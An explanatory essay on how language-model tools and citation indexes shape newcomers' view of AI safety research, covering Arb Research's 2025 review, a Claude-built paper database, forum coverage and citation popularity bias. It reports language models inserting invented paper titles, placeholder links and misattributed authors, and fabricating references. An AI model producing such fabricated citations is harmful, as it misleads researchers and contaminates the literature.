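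In *A few thoughts on #arXivgate*, the blogger luispedro objected to holding all co-authors equally responsible, arguing that responsibility should fall on those with the power to change things. luispedro also raised the fear that a junior author could face restrictions for the rest of their career. The usual limit of three papers would make the penalty much milder, but a year is still a long time for a student who needs to publish.

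Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The penalty also gives authors more reason to check that their references exist than that the cited papers support their claims, because a survey that misdescribes thirty real papers would probably not trigger it.

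### Where new surveys of AI safety will appear

These rules will probably mean fewer new AI safety surveys on arXiv and more on forums and personal sites, where authors can post immediately. Nobody seems to have counted the surveys before and after October 2025, so this is a guess. Some authors may instead wait for a journal or conference to accept their survey, or add a small experiment and submit it as an ordinary research paper.

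If the guess is right, a tool that searches only scholarly indexes will tend to return older surveys. Many of these will date from the first ten months of 2025, because the rule applies only to new submissions. 2025 had the highest share of machine-written reviews of the three years that Elazar and Antoniak studied, so the rule may take time to improve what a newcomer finds.

An assistant that searches the open web could find a newer survey on a forum or personal site that no arXiv moderator has screened. On a forum, a newcomer can read the comments, where researchers may have pointed out missing work or disputed the author's categories. A personal site may not have comments, so the newcomer would have to check the survey against some of the papers it cites.

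## What happened when people mapped AI safety research with language models?

Most of the measurements so far come from medicine, meteorology and machine learning. In AI safety, there are two well-documented attempts to map the field with a language model's help, one by an experienced team and one by a newcomer. Both described their methods in enough detail to show where a model helped and where it caused mistakes.

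### How Arb Research collected its papers

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. Its compilers gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. They added every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post under "AI", four people's link collections, several conference and workshop pages, and whatever they noticed while reading Twitter for a year.

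These sources partly fill one another's gaps. Searching by author can find a paper that uses none of the three phrases, and the forums include work that was never posted to arXiv. The searches are most likely to miss papers by lesser-known authors who use other vocabulary, since only a link collection, a conference page or luck would lead to them.

The compilers collected the first 300 or so links by hand. Because the number was growing fast, they then wrote simple programs to collect pages, and used a language model to extract details such as metadata, filter out irrelevant links and assign the rest to research agendas. They gave the model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but still found "systematic omissions" in the automated pass. They don't describe the pattern, but they mention complaints of "LLM laziness" from heavy users of these tools and say they know of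 no proper study of it.

The compilers responded by manually reviewing and reclassifying all the links that the model had kept. This was better for correcting wrong categories than for recovering wrongly discarded papers, which could return only if someone found them another way. The compilers reduced the risk of losing papers by filtering "conservatively", which presumably means keeping doubtful links, and by adding many links themselves.

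The review took far more human work than giving a chatbot a single prompt. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, or about 140 hours in total if an entry means one of the 70 or so agendas. Ten friends in AI safety then reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the compilers asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best. Newcomers could read the finished list for free.

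### What the published counts mean

The review gives several totals, which are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 3,300 | Candidate links in the data that Arb Research released |
| More than 2,000 | Links to papers, organisations and posts in the "raw scrape" |
| About 700 | Links from the raw scrape that made it into the review |
| About 800 | Links in the finished review |

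*Methodology*, a page on the review's website, repeats these figures without explaining how the raw scrape relates to the 3,300 candidates. The smaller number may be an earlier count or leave out some sources. The compilers kept somewhere between a fifth and a third of what they collected, depending on which number is the right starting point.

The difference between 700 and 800 probably comes from repeats and from links the compilers added by hand. The numbers of outputs printed under the review's headings add up to 826, but the same paper can appear under several headings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper, appears under at least four. The list of 57 outputs on red-teaming (attempting to make models misbehave) includes the auditing tool Petri twice. The review therefore covers fewer than 800 separate works. The field is growing far more slowly than the list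 of links, at around 20% a year by the compilers' estimate.

### The categories stayed human

The compilers drafted their categories from the previous year's list, their own expertise and the first papers they collected. They also asked a model to update the categories to fit the papers, but "the results weren't very good". They separately tried automated clustering, which groups texts by similarity, and it disappointed them too. In the end, they divided the work by agenda and split or merged many of the agendas as they went.

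They published no measurements or examples of these failures, and they used models from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do better. But the task is probably hard, since some of Arb Research's agendas exist because certain people work together or share an aim, which the text of a paper may not reveal. Choosing the categories also involves deciding what readers need, because the same papers can support more than one scheme. In 2025 the compilers changed the main division from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box", meaning work on a model's behaviour and work on its internals. They also added a top-level category for research that starts from the interaction of many agents.

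Another option is to define the categories in writing before sorting any papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) does this in a study of 69,290 conference papers. Its category for frontier AI safety covers research on understanding, aligning or securing "highly capable" systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Research explaining narrow or already deployed models belongs to a different category, alongside truthfulness and reliability. Written definitions make the sorting easier to check, since anyone can compare a paper with them. But two papers that use the same interpretability method could end up in different categories because one studied a more capable model.

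The study also excludes papers from workshops and from dataset and benchmark tracks. That is reasonable for comparing conferences, but a newcomer who used the same collection as a map of AI safety would miss much of the work on testing models, which often appears in those places.

### Invented titles on working links

After publication, a commenter reported errors in the review's section on "Neglected Approaches", which covers a search for overlooked alignment ideas by the company AE Studio. The commenter, who seems to work there, said that all three papers listed had invented titles, including "Learning Representations of Alignment" and "Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment". The links were correct, but the AE Studio papers they led to had quite different titles, such as *Momentum Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models*.

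The section also listed a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which doesn't seem to exist. Its link looked like a LessWrong address but had the word "example" where the post's ID should have been, so the commenter concluded that a language model had inserted a placeholder. The commenter wondered how many other sections had the same problem.

Arb Research had invited readers to report mistakes. A later, corrected copy of the review gives the three papers their real titles and leaves the line for critiques blank. The blank line might mean either that nobody has criticised the approach or that the compilers didn't find the criticism.

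Another reader asked how much AI assistance had gone into the review. The compilers replied that they had written it entirely themselves, and pointed to the methods section for the specific ways they had used language models. That section lists metadata extraction and final formatting among the automated steps. Titles are metadata, so the invented ones may have come from one of those steps, even if people wrote all the descriptions.

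The corrected copy still has another kind of mistake. In the section on synthetic data for alignment, six of the eight papers seem to be credited to the wrong authors. For example, the section credits a paper on "inoculation prompting" to Said Boulite and colleagues, while another section correctly credits it to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. It also credits *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to Haotian Jiang and colleagues, though the paper is credited to Jiaxin Wen and colleagues elsewhere. The section's own list of researchers includes people who did write those papers, such as Wichers, Wen, Rylan Schaeffer and Benjamin Newman, but it doesn't credit any of them with a paper. It isn't clear whether a model invented the pairings or a program matched the papers to the wrong records.

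Mistakes in titles and authors do little harm when a reader clicks the link, because it still leads to the right paper. They do more harm when a newcomer copies an invented title into a bibliography, because this adds a fabricated reference to the literature, and the working link makes the mistake harder to suspect. A link checker of the kind Rao and colleagues tested would have caught the placeholder critique but passed all three invented titles.

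Nobody has audited the whole list, so its error rate is unknown. If the three titles and six author lines were the only errors, about 1% of the 826 entries would be wrong, and a reader who checked ten at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding one. But the known errors were all in two sections. All three papers in one had bad titles, and six of the eight in the other seem to have bad authors. Someone checking a list like this would do better to check one entry from each section than to pick entries at random, since a faulty step in the pipeline may spoil an entire section without affecting the others.

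The person who found the invented titles already knew the papers' real titles. A newcomer reading the same section would have had little reason to doubt the invented ones.

### A newcomer's database

In 2026, a former quantitative trader who posts under the name Corm built a much larger database with Claude. Corm had a fairly technical background but no computer science doctorate, and had spent about a month seeing how much someone could learn and do in AI safety starting from scratch. Corm built the database partly because datasets were hard to find. Useful ones are often in little-known papers, and Corm thought that asking an AI to look for them depended too much on what a web search happened to return.

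Corm first asked Claude to find as many AI safety papers as it could, along with any existing lists of them. This produced about 350 seed papers. Corm then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of the seeds. Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety and recorded a summary, tags, the authors and the year for each. When Corm published the database, it held close to 4,000 papers, nearly all from 2020 onwards. Sonnet 4.6 did about 70% of the work, and the more expensive Opus 4.6 did the rest.

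The summaries are mainly for other models to read. The full text of 4,000 papers won't fit in one prompt, but an AI assistant working on a particular problem can read short descriptions of all of them and decide which papers to open. Corm found this helpful when planning new projects, and used it to find datasets for a project on removing Chinese Communist Party bias from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. This is one person's experience with their own tool, but the task was real, and a newcomer would have trouble doing something similar by hand.

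Corm thought much less of the literature, judging that most of the papers weren't substantive and blaming academic incentives to publish novel work that other academics will cite. Many experienced researchers might agree, but this is a harsh verdict from someone a month into the field, and a short summary can make a careful paper look trivial.

### What the three-citation rule can't reach

Corm's rule is a form of snowballing, but it adds only later papers that cite the seeds, not the papers the seeds cite. An important early paper that every seed cites would be left out unless Claude had found it at the start or it cited three seeds itself.

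The direction of citation also disadvantages older papers, because a paper can cite only what already exists. If the 350 seeds had come out evenly over the six years from 2020 to 2025, a paper written at the end of 2020 could have cited about 58 of them, while one written at the end of 2025 could have cited all 350. Corm acknowledges that the database is biased towards recent work and is probably missing papers, especially from 2020 and 2021.

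Forum posts have a different problem, which is that a post linking to ten of the seeds counts as citing none if the citation database has no record of those links. Corm says that blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version are underrepresented. Claude's original search found a couple of posts, which could enter as seeds, but the rule could add hardly any more.

The rule also favours papers from the same research tradition as the seeds. Corm recognises this bias too, and some simple arithmetic suggests how strong it might be. Suppose that papers in one tradition cite an average of *m* seeds each, and that which seeds a paper cites is a matter of chance. The share of those papers that cite at least three is then roughly

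1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

| Average number of seeds cited | Share of papers that pass the rule |
|---|---|
| 4 | 76% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1% |

If papers in one research tradition cite an average of four seed papers and those in another cite an average of one, a threshold of three would make a paper from the second tradition about a tenth as likely to be included. A moderate difference in citation habits would therefore leave that tradition nearly absent. This could easily happen to papers on the ethics side of the divide that Roytburg and Miller describe, or to work from law or economics that is relevant to AI governance. Short papers would also be less likely to be included because they have fewer references.

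Real citations aren't random, so the table only illustrates the effect. Authors who cite one seed are likely to cite related ones, which would help a paper close to a cluster of seeds but not one far from all of them.

Lowering the threshold to one citation would let in far more of the neglected papers. In the example, 63% of the papers in a tradition whose papers average one such citation would pass, instead of 8%. But it would also let in many more papers that only mention a well-known safety result in passing, and Claude already accepted fewer than half of the 8,000 papers that met the stricter rule. Choosing the seeds more carefully would take less work. Adding a dozen central papers from each tradition of interest raises that tradition's average without changing the rule for the others.

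After the citation count, Corm kept only the papers that Claude was confident were relevant, which removed about 5,000. Arb Research instead filtered conservatively and had people go through what remained. Corm's approach makes for a cleaner database, but a model is least likely to be confident about papers on the field's disputed borders. Corm doesn't report checking the rejected papers, so we don't know how many of them were relevant. Reading the abstracts of a random sample of 200 would give a rough estimate in a day or two.

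Searching by citation can find papers that a keyword search would miss. A paper on steerability that never mentions alignment could enter Corm's database if it cites three seeds, while the keyword part of Arb Research's search would find it only because the compilers thought to add "steerability". Arb Research's method is better at finding forum posts and papers by authors known to work in the field. Anyone with the time could combine the two.

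### What readers asked for

Several readers immediately noticed that forum posts were missing. One asked whether the database included LessWrong posts, offered to suggest authors, and pointed to an existing collection of alignment research that could supply the posts. Corm replied that the first search had found a few posts but clearly not enough, and that it was hard to think of a systematic way to collect them. Corm later began working on an approach that started from this collection. The reader who had suggested it noted that it needed work and didn't yet include comments on the posts, where authors often answer objections.

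Another reader asked about Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, and the online journal Distill. Both sites have published some of the best-known interpretability research. Corm found that the database included most of the Transformer Circuits papers, because they had arXiv versions, but was missing two of them and everything from Distill. A newcomer to interpretability who relied on the database would have started without articles that many later papers build on.

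The reader, a former member of the team behind Transformer Circuits, had overlooked the arXiv versions because they had almost no citations. Presumably people cite the web pages instead. This is another problem for a rule based on citations, because an index that treats the two versions as separate works may record almost none of the citations to a well-known paper. Other papers then get no credit for citing it. The reader also said that the web versions contain many extra results, and recommended the team's monthly updates.

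Other requests concerned the tags. One reader wanted "adversarial robustness" divided into narrower topics, such as attacks that require access to a model's internals and attacks that don't. The reader who suggested forum authors wanted Claude to distinguish work on making current systems behave from work intended to hold up for a superintelligence, since both are called alignment. Experts could point out these problems because Corm had published the database and asked for comments. Nobody else reviews a private report from a deep-research assistant unless its user shares it.

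Corm also had Claude score each paper for novelty, applicability and the computing power it required, but advised readers not to trust the scores much.

### Maps that update themselves

Other projects leave more of the selection to a model. *The Guardrail*, a free website, collects new arXiv papers every day and uses Gemini 3 Flash to process them. It also covers the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. Each week it ranks ten papers by significance and novelty and emails the list to readers. Its developer says the model isn't perfect but catches most things, and gives no measurements. A digest like this saves people already working in the field hours of scanning abstracts. It is less suited to newcomers because it relies on much the same kind of novelty score that Corm told readers not to trust, and judging what is new requires a good knowledge of earlier work.

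Longterm Wiki uses a language model to write whole pages about AI safety, organisations and related topics. A basic page costs about $3 to $6. The wiki's creator calls it early and experimental, and warns that a percentage or grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess. Every page gets an importance rating, such as 42 out of 100 for *OpenAI Deep Research February 2025*. A newcomer deciding what to read could easily mistake such a rating for a measurement.

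### Has anyone tested the assistants directly?

No one seems to have published a test that scores what deep-research assistants find when given a set of questions about AI safety literature. The closest tests are of survey generators. Wang and colleagues tested AutoSurvey on 20 topics about language models, including alignment, safety and explainability, and matched each topic with a human-written survey. *SurveyX* and *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) also used lists of 20 topics that include alignment and safety.

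These tests provide little evidence about how a newcomer to AI safety would fare. The main results combine all 20 topics, so good surveys of recommendation systems and medicine could mask a weak one of alignment. Wang and colleagues didn't include scalable oversight, AI control or governance among their topics. The human surveys on alignment, safety and explainability date from 2023, before much of the work a newcomer would now want to know about. The tests also leave out research posted on forums, which AutoSurvey can't retrieve.

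For the human part of its evaluation, *SurveyX* recruited six PhD students with experience writing surveys about language models. They could assess whether a survey resembled a competent one, but couldn't easily tell whether it would help a newcomer to the subject.

The closest evidence on deep-research assistants is a general evaluation. FutureSearch, which develops its own AI research tools, tested OpenAI's Deep Research shortly after its launch in February 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, FutureSearch documented six failures and concluded that the assistant was inconsistent and, though better than some competing systems, fell well short of human researchers.

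The broader problems FutureSearch found are still worth checking for in a report on AI safety, though six failures by an assistant that is nearly two years old can't establish an error rate for current ones. The assistant often stated wrong answers confidently and frequently chose company blogs or spam sites over authoritative sources. FutureSearch considered incomplete research that looked comprehensive particularly dangerous. Avoiding company blogs needs some care in AI safety, because a laboratory's research blog may be the original source of a result, while another company's blog merely repeats it.

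## Do the tools miss forum posts and laboratory web pages?

Tools built on a scholarly index probably miss most forum posts and many laboratory pages, because these indexes mainly collect formal papers. Assistants that search the open web can reach both, depending on how they search and what each site allows. A tool given the posts directly avoids these problems, but someone has to choose the posts and keep the collection up to date.

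### What the indexes collect

Semantic Scholar collects papers from more than 50 sources, including arXiv, publishers and its own web crawler, according to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023). These sources usually supply little more than a title, authors, a venue and a date, often with a link to a PDF. A program then extracts the text and bibliography from the PDF, and Semantic Scholar uses the bibliographies to link papers by citation. A typical forum post doesn't suit this process because it has no PDF and cites other work through hyperlinks. Kinney and colleagues don't mention forums. A laboratory report published as a PDF is more likely to be included, since the crawler might find it.

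OpenAlex is larger, with over 320 million works. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists arXiv, PubMed, thousands of university repositories, and the agencies that register DOIs among the main inputs, but no forums. Records can also come from the public web, but OpenAlex's *Overview* says that nearly all records from arXiv and a few other trusted sources can become new works, while those from noisier sources must meet a stricter standard.

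An author can get around this by depositing a post in a repository that issues DOIs, but searches may still miss it. In November 2025 OpenAlex added more than 190 million works from DataCite, one of the DOI agencies, and from thousands of repositories. According to OpenAlex's *xpac*, programs that query the database don't get these works by default because the data were of lower quality. A tool that kept the default setting would miss any post among them.

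Tools can also apply their own filters. Elicit removes duplicates and incomplete records from the indexes it draws on, and searches the remaining 138 million papers. It includes preprints and working papers but excludes books, dissertations and "non-academic publications". Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical alignment work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, so someone who used only Elicit to learn about it would miss much of it.

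Google Scholar is the most open of the three, because it crawls ordinary websites. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* accept both web pages and PDFs, but a site must consist primarily of scholarly articles. That is a problem for LessWrong, which also hosts fiction and event listings. The guidelines also call for hidden, machine-readable tags giving each article's title, author and date. Without them, software has to infer these details from the page layout, and may get them wrong or leave the article out.

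Google Scholar does include some forum posts. One EA Forum user's search found about 48 of that forum's posts there, some with the wrong titles, though Google Scholar warns that counts from this kind of search are unreliable. Forum users suggested that Google had found the posts because academic papers cited them. If so, the posts in Google Scholar are mostly ones that academics already knew about, which newcomers need the least help finding.

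A personal site can get into Google Scholar. In the comments on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a LessWrong post from January 2023, Gwern listed the tags that got gwern.net included. LessWrong could add similar tags, though these may not be enough to get it included, given Google's rule about what a site must mainly contain. Yalvacer later asked LessWrong, in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, to add a citation generator as well. Someone who reviews code for the site was willing to accept one if a volunteer wrote it. Another commenter pointed out that the listed authors are sometimes usernames rather than real names, which makes citation awkward.

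Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs, is another way to bring informal work into the citation system. It monitors registered blogs, and posts in the archive have DOIs. *The spin-offs from adding citations to blog posts* describes how the archive identifies the citations in each post and lists them as references. An AI safety blog could join such a service, but its writers would have to include proper citations as well as links.

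### When a work has two versions

Laboratories sometimes publish a result as a web page and put a copy on arXiv. The copy does not always solve the problem, because citations may still go to the web page, as happened with some of the Transformer Circuits papers.

To get this right, an index must identify the two versions as the same work and match each reference in other papers to that work. Semantic Scholar first groups records with similar titles, then compares their abstracts, authors and other details. If the authors gave the arXiv version a new title, as people often do when they turn a post into a paper, Semantic Scholar may never compare the two. It also matches references by looking for similar titles and authors.

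OpenAlex matches references by DOI where it can, but ordinary web pages don't have one. For references without a DOI, it uses other details, which is less reliable. According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, "references to unknown works are dropped". So if a paper cites ten forum posts that OpenAlex doesn't hold, OpenAlex's record of the paper will show none of them. A program that follows citations through OpenAlex can't reach those posts, although a person reading the paper's bibliography would see them.

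Google Scholar tries to group all versions of a work and add up their citations. Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* says this can significantly improve a work's position in the results, because citation count is an important part of the ranking. But Google Scholar sometimes splits one work's citations among several entries, which Gwern periodically merges by hand.

Suppose 200 papers have cited a three-year-old result, 188 of them citing the web page and 12 the arXiv copy. SurveyG, a survey generator, builds each survey around eight to ten foundation papers, which it picks by dividing citations by one plus the paper's age in years. The result would score 50 with all 200 citations but 3 with only the arXiv copy's 12, and with a score of 3 it would probably not be picked.

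The tools can also get dates wrong. Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI appeared on arXiv more than a year after its first publication. A tool that takes its dates from arXiv would place the report too late in a timeline of the field and might describe responses to it as earlier work.

### Should forum authors post on arXiv as well?

Alignment researchers debated on LessWrong in 2022 whether to put their work on arXiv. The main argument in favour was that a paper on arXiv shows up in Google Scholar, reaches people through arXiv newsletters and can collect citations, which bring more readers and further citations. Supporters also thought that an arXiv paper makes it clearer who had an idea first and is easier to cite in an academic paper or on Wikipedia. One supporter, who had written evidence summaries for government and industry, said that these almost always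 left out anything missing from Google Scholar and the publication repositories.

The same reasoning now applies to AI tools, perhaps more strongly, because a tool that searches only an index can't find a post outside it, whereas a human researcher who hears about the post can still read it.

People disagreed about how much work it takes to submit to arXiv. One mathematician with 28 papers there usually needed less than 15 minutes per submission. But arXiv twice rejected an analysis of grokking (a model's sudden shift from memorising examples to solving the general problem) by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. He first submitted a plain PDF of the post, then paid to have it typeset and tried again. Others thought the content was clearly suitable. arXiv also rejected a long series on brain-like AI, which its author then put on another repository, OSF. First-time authors may need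 an endorsement.

Turning a post into a paper can also take longer than writing the post. One author spent perhaps 20 hours on a post about why people work on the foundations of AI agents. Converting it took another 89 hours, plus between 20 and 60 from a colleague. They considered much of that time well spent because it went into new text, figures and references, but some went into getting the margins right.

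Dan Hendrycks, who has put many safety papers on arXiv, favoured posting only the very best forum work there. As a rule of thumb, Hendrycks suggested leaving out anything that took less than about 300 hours, partly to avoid annoying the moderators. Another commenter pointed out that some authors avoid publicity because they don't want to speed up AI development.

These objections suggest that cross-posting will close only part of the gap. The posts that reach arXiv will tend to be long, polished and written by people who have time for formatting. A two-page criticism of a method or a note reporting a failed experiment is unlikely to get there. Surveys have also become harder to cross-post because arXiv's computer science section now requires peer review for them.

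### What an assistant on the open web can reach

Whether a tool finds forum posts may depend on how the question is worded. One sceptic in the arXiv debate doubted that there was much of a problem, because web searches on AI safety topics already put LessWrong and the Alignment Forum at the top. That may still be true for some questions, but a newcomer who asks about "supervising systems more capable than their users" may get different results from someone who uses the forum's phrase, "scalable oversight". An assistant also has to choose which results to open, and it may treat a pseudonymous forum post as less trustworthy than a university page.

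The site also has to allow the assistant to read its pages. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, told forum owners that AI answers were already drawing on their communities' knowledge, and explained how to make a site easier for AI agents to read. One forum owner asked in reply why they should let AI crawlers flood their server. A user may not notice when a site blocks the assistant, because a report doesn't necessarily list the pages that the assistant failed to open.

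Finally, the assistant must be able to read the page. Menus, scripts and comment boxes can make this harder, so some sites also offer their pages in Markdown, a simple text format. *Supporting Markdown Search For LLMs* (2026), a developer's blog post, says that the coding agent Claude Code now looks for Markdown versions automatically but that few sites provide them.

LessWrong's instructions for AI agents describe Markdown versions of most pages and a search function that an agent can call directly. An agent can also list the latest posts, read everything by one author, or fetch the comments on a post with the highest-rated ones first. The comments are especially useful to a newcomer because an objection to a post may appear only there. Alignment Forum posts normally appear on LessWrong too, so this interface covers much of the informal literature.

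It doesn't guarantee that a given assistant will use the interface, though. A deep-research product may send its queries to a general search engine instead. In Claude's chat app, a user may have to add LessWrong to a list of allowed sites and then start a new conversation before Claude can call the interface. Agents can also request a compact version of a post, which saves space by omitting some images, tables and mathematics. In a technical post, this could remove the result itself.

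Laboratory sites vary more because each company decides which crawlers to admit and whether to publish a result as a PDF, an ordinary page or an interactive article. Someone entering interpretability should therefore test their assistant on Transformer Circuits separately, even if it handles LessWrong well.

### Giving a tool the posts directly

The most reliable way to get a tool to read forum posts is to supply them. Volunteers maintain the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which was built for uses like this and grew out of the collection that Kirchner and colleagues made in 2022. The version on Hugging Face has 14,271 documents from the Alignment Forum, arXiv, Distill, Transformer Circuits, the OpenAI and DeepMind research blogs, newsletters, YouTube videos, and selected LessWrong and EA Forum posts. At least one chatbot has used the dataset.

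A tool with this dataset doesn't depend on crawlers or on Google's ranking. It still has to search, because 14,271 documents are too many to read at once, but it can search the full text of posts and papers together. The records for forum posts can also include karma (the score from readers' votes), which is a rough measure of what the community thought of each post.

The main problem with StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* is its age. In August 2024 the latest files on its page were nine months old, so they couldn't have included Anthropic's April 2024 note on detecting sleeper agents. In 2026, the dataset's main maintainer confirmed in the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that the Hugging Face version was out of date, and recommended using the code to collect fresh copies. The published list of sources also lacks the newer alignment blogs from Anthropic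 and OpenAI.

For a narrow topic, a newcomer can collect posts by hand. Saving thirty posts from an existing reading list as text and uploading them to a tool such as NotebookLM would avoid every access problem described above. The tool might still treat a passing mention as a serious discussion, as NotebookLM did with the Spanish plume articles, but the newcomer would know which posts it had access to.

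### Should forum work count as much as papers?

The best argument for giving forum posts as much weight as papers is that they often come first. People in the field may have been discussing a result for months before it appears on arXiv. Forums also contain criticism that journals and conferences rarely publish, and a review that omits it may present a research agenda as its supporters would. Much of the field's theory is on a forum, so excluding posts because of where they appeared would remove whole topics.

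Nobody has to check a forum post before it goes up, though, and the quality varies enormously. Yalvacer blames some of the neglect of forum research in policy reports on the lack of a citation tool, but still doesn't think most AI posts on LessWrong are fit to cite in those reports. Votes help, but they partly measure whether readers agree with a post or enjoyed it. Forums also have their own slant. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* carries a warning to people training models that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. A newcomer who read only those posts could get a distorted idea of what most AI safety researchers work on.

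When a student asked how to justify using LessWrong in a dissertation, a reply in *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source* sensibly said that it depends on the post, since some resemble unreviewed papers and others resemble news reports, textbook chapters or primary sources. A post that describes an experiment and shares its code deserves about as much trust as a preprint by the same people. A post that argues for a prediction is good evidence that somebody holds that view, but much weaker evidence that the prediction is right.

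AI tools often fail to make this distinction. They may write that "research shows" something when the source is one person's argument on a forum. Leaving out forum posts would prevent that mistake, but newcomers would miss too much, at least in alignment theory. It is better to include them and ask the tool to state what kind of document each source is and whether anyone has reviewed or replied to it.

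### A check that anyone can run

A newcomer can find out which sources a tool cites on their topic by asking it the same question with and without the names of the main forums and laboratory sites. The tool's documentation shows only which sources it could reach.

A newcomer can test an assistant by choosing a narrow question and finding about five forum posts or laboratory pages that a good answer should include. The agendas in Arb Research's 2025 review are a convenient place to look for them. Without mentioning these sources, the newcomer asks the assistant the question three times, each time in a new conversation with any memory feature turned off. They then ask it three more times in the same way, adding only a sentence that tells the assistant to search LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Transformer Circuits, and the research blogs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For each report,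 they count the forum and laboratory sources and note which of the chosen sources appear.

Repeating the question matters because results vary by chance from run to run. In the test by Romanov and colleagues, one run of the same request could find twice as many sources as another. Even if the extra sentence made no difference, there would be a one-in-20 chance that all three reports with it had more forum and laboratory sources than all three without it (ignoring ties). With six reports, you can therefore detect a large effect but not a small one.

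| Targets found with the plain question | Targets found with the sites named | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | Most | The tool already covers these sites | Use the plain question |
| Few | Most | The tool can reach the sites but doesn't look there or ranks them low | Name the sites every time |
| Few | Few | The tool can't open the pages, or its search doesn't return them | Give it the address of one target |

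In the last case, the newcomer can ask the tool to open the target page and report a specific detail, preferably from a recent comment, because a model may be able to summarise a well-known post from memory. If the tool succeeds, the problem is its search, and pasting in a list of links will help. If it fails, the site or the product is probably blocking access, and the newcomer will have to upload the text. A tool that searches only a scholarly index will usually end up in the bottom row, however the question is worded.

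A higher count isn't always an improvement, because an assistant told to search LessWrong may include weak posts. If it cites only a dozen sources, those posts may displace good papers. Before adding the extra sentence to every request, it is worth reading two or three of the added posts and checking which papers disappeared.

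## Do the tools favour work that is already highly cited?

In 1968 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much receive more. Similarly, highly cited papers collect more citations because they are easier to find.

An AI tool can favour highly cited work in three ways. Its language model may have learned more about famous papers because they appear more often in its training data. Its search engine may rank results by citation count. The model may also favour search results that show signs of status, such as the name of a leading conference.

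A newcomer should probably read many of the famous papers first, so recommending them isn't in itself popularity bias. It is hard to measure whether a tool recommends too many, and most experiments compare a model's choices with those of human authors, who have biases of their own.

### References from memory

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested what GPT-4 cites without search. The researchers took 166 machine-learning papers that appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, and replaced the citations in each introduction with anonymous markers. GPT-4 then suggested a reference for each marker. About 64% of its suggestions matched a real work, and the median citation count of these works was 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers had originally cited. The gap remained after the researchers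 allowed for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

In the same experiment, when GPT-4 suggested a work that didn't exist, the work that the human authors had cited tended to have relatively few citations. The model therefore seems more likely to make up a reference when the right paper is obscure. A newcomer who deletes the fabricated entries from a chatbot's reading list will be left with mostly famous papers and won't know which lesser-known ones are missing.

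*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, tested which references GPT-4o suggests when given the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers from many fields. About 90% of the suggested references that exist were among the top 10% most cited for their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the papers' own references.

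In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the bias depends on why an author cites a paper. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed one citing sentence at a time. They gave a model the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works originally cited. The model wrote a replacement sentence and named that many works. A second model labelled each human and generated sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

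The six models cited papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those humans chose for the same purpose, and the figure for GPT-5.1 was 3.6. These numbers seem to describe supporting citations, where the gap was widest. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, for which two older models, Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose papers with somewhat fewer citations than humans did. The paper's abstract suggests that the preference for popular papers is stronger in contrasting citations, but in the results only the preference for older papers is stronger there. The papers that models chose for contrast were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those humans chose.

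Models also wrote fewer critical sentences. About 19% of the human sentences were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' sentences. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases, and it supported the work it cited in 12% to 31%. In one example, the human sentence cited evidence that language models lack a working ability to reason about other people's minds. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that such abilities can emerge in language models.

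Even with web search, GPT-5.1 wrote contrasting sentences only about 10% of the time, while a third of the human sentences in the sample were contrasting. Liu and colleagues didn't report whether search led the model to choose more or less highly cited papers.

The setup may exaggerate the preference for famous papers. A human author knows what the whole paper argues, while the model saw only a few lines and may have chosen a well-known work because it couldn't tell which specific one belonged there. Still, a newcomer's short question gives a chatbot even less context. Humans tended to choose recent and less-cited papers for contrasting citations, and a newcomer needs those papers to learn about a subfield's disagreements. A general request may return mainly supporters of an approach, so it makes sense to ask for its critics separately.

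### Search engines that count citations

*Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) describes Google Scholar as the most used multidisciplinary academic search engine of the past two decades. *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* (2023) argues that its preference for highly cited articles contributes to the Matthew effect. Some survey generators, including SurveyG and SurveyWeave, also use citation counts when choosing papers.

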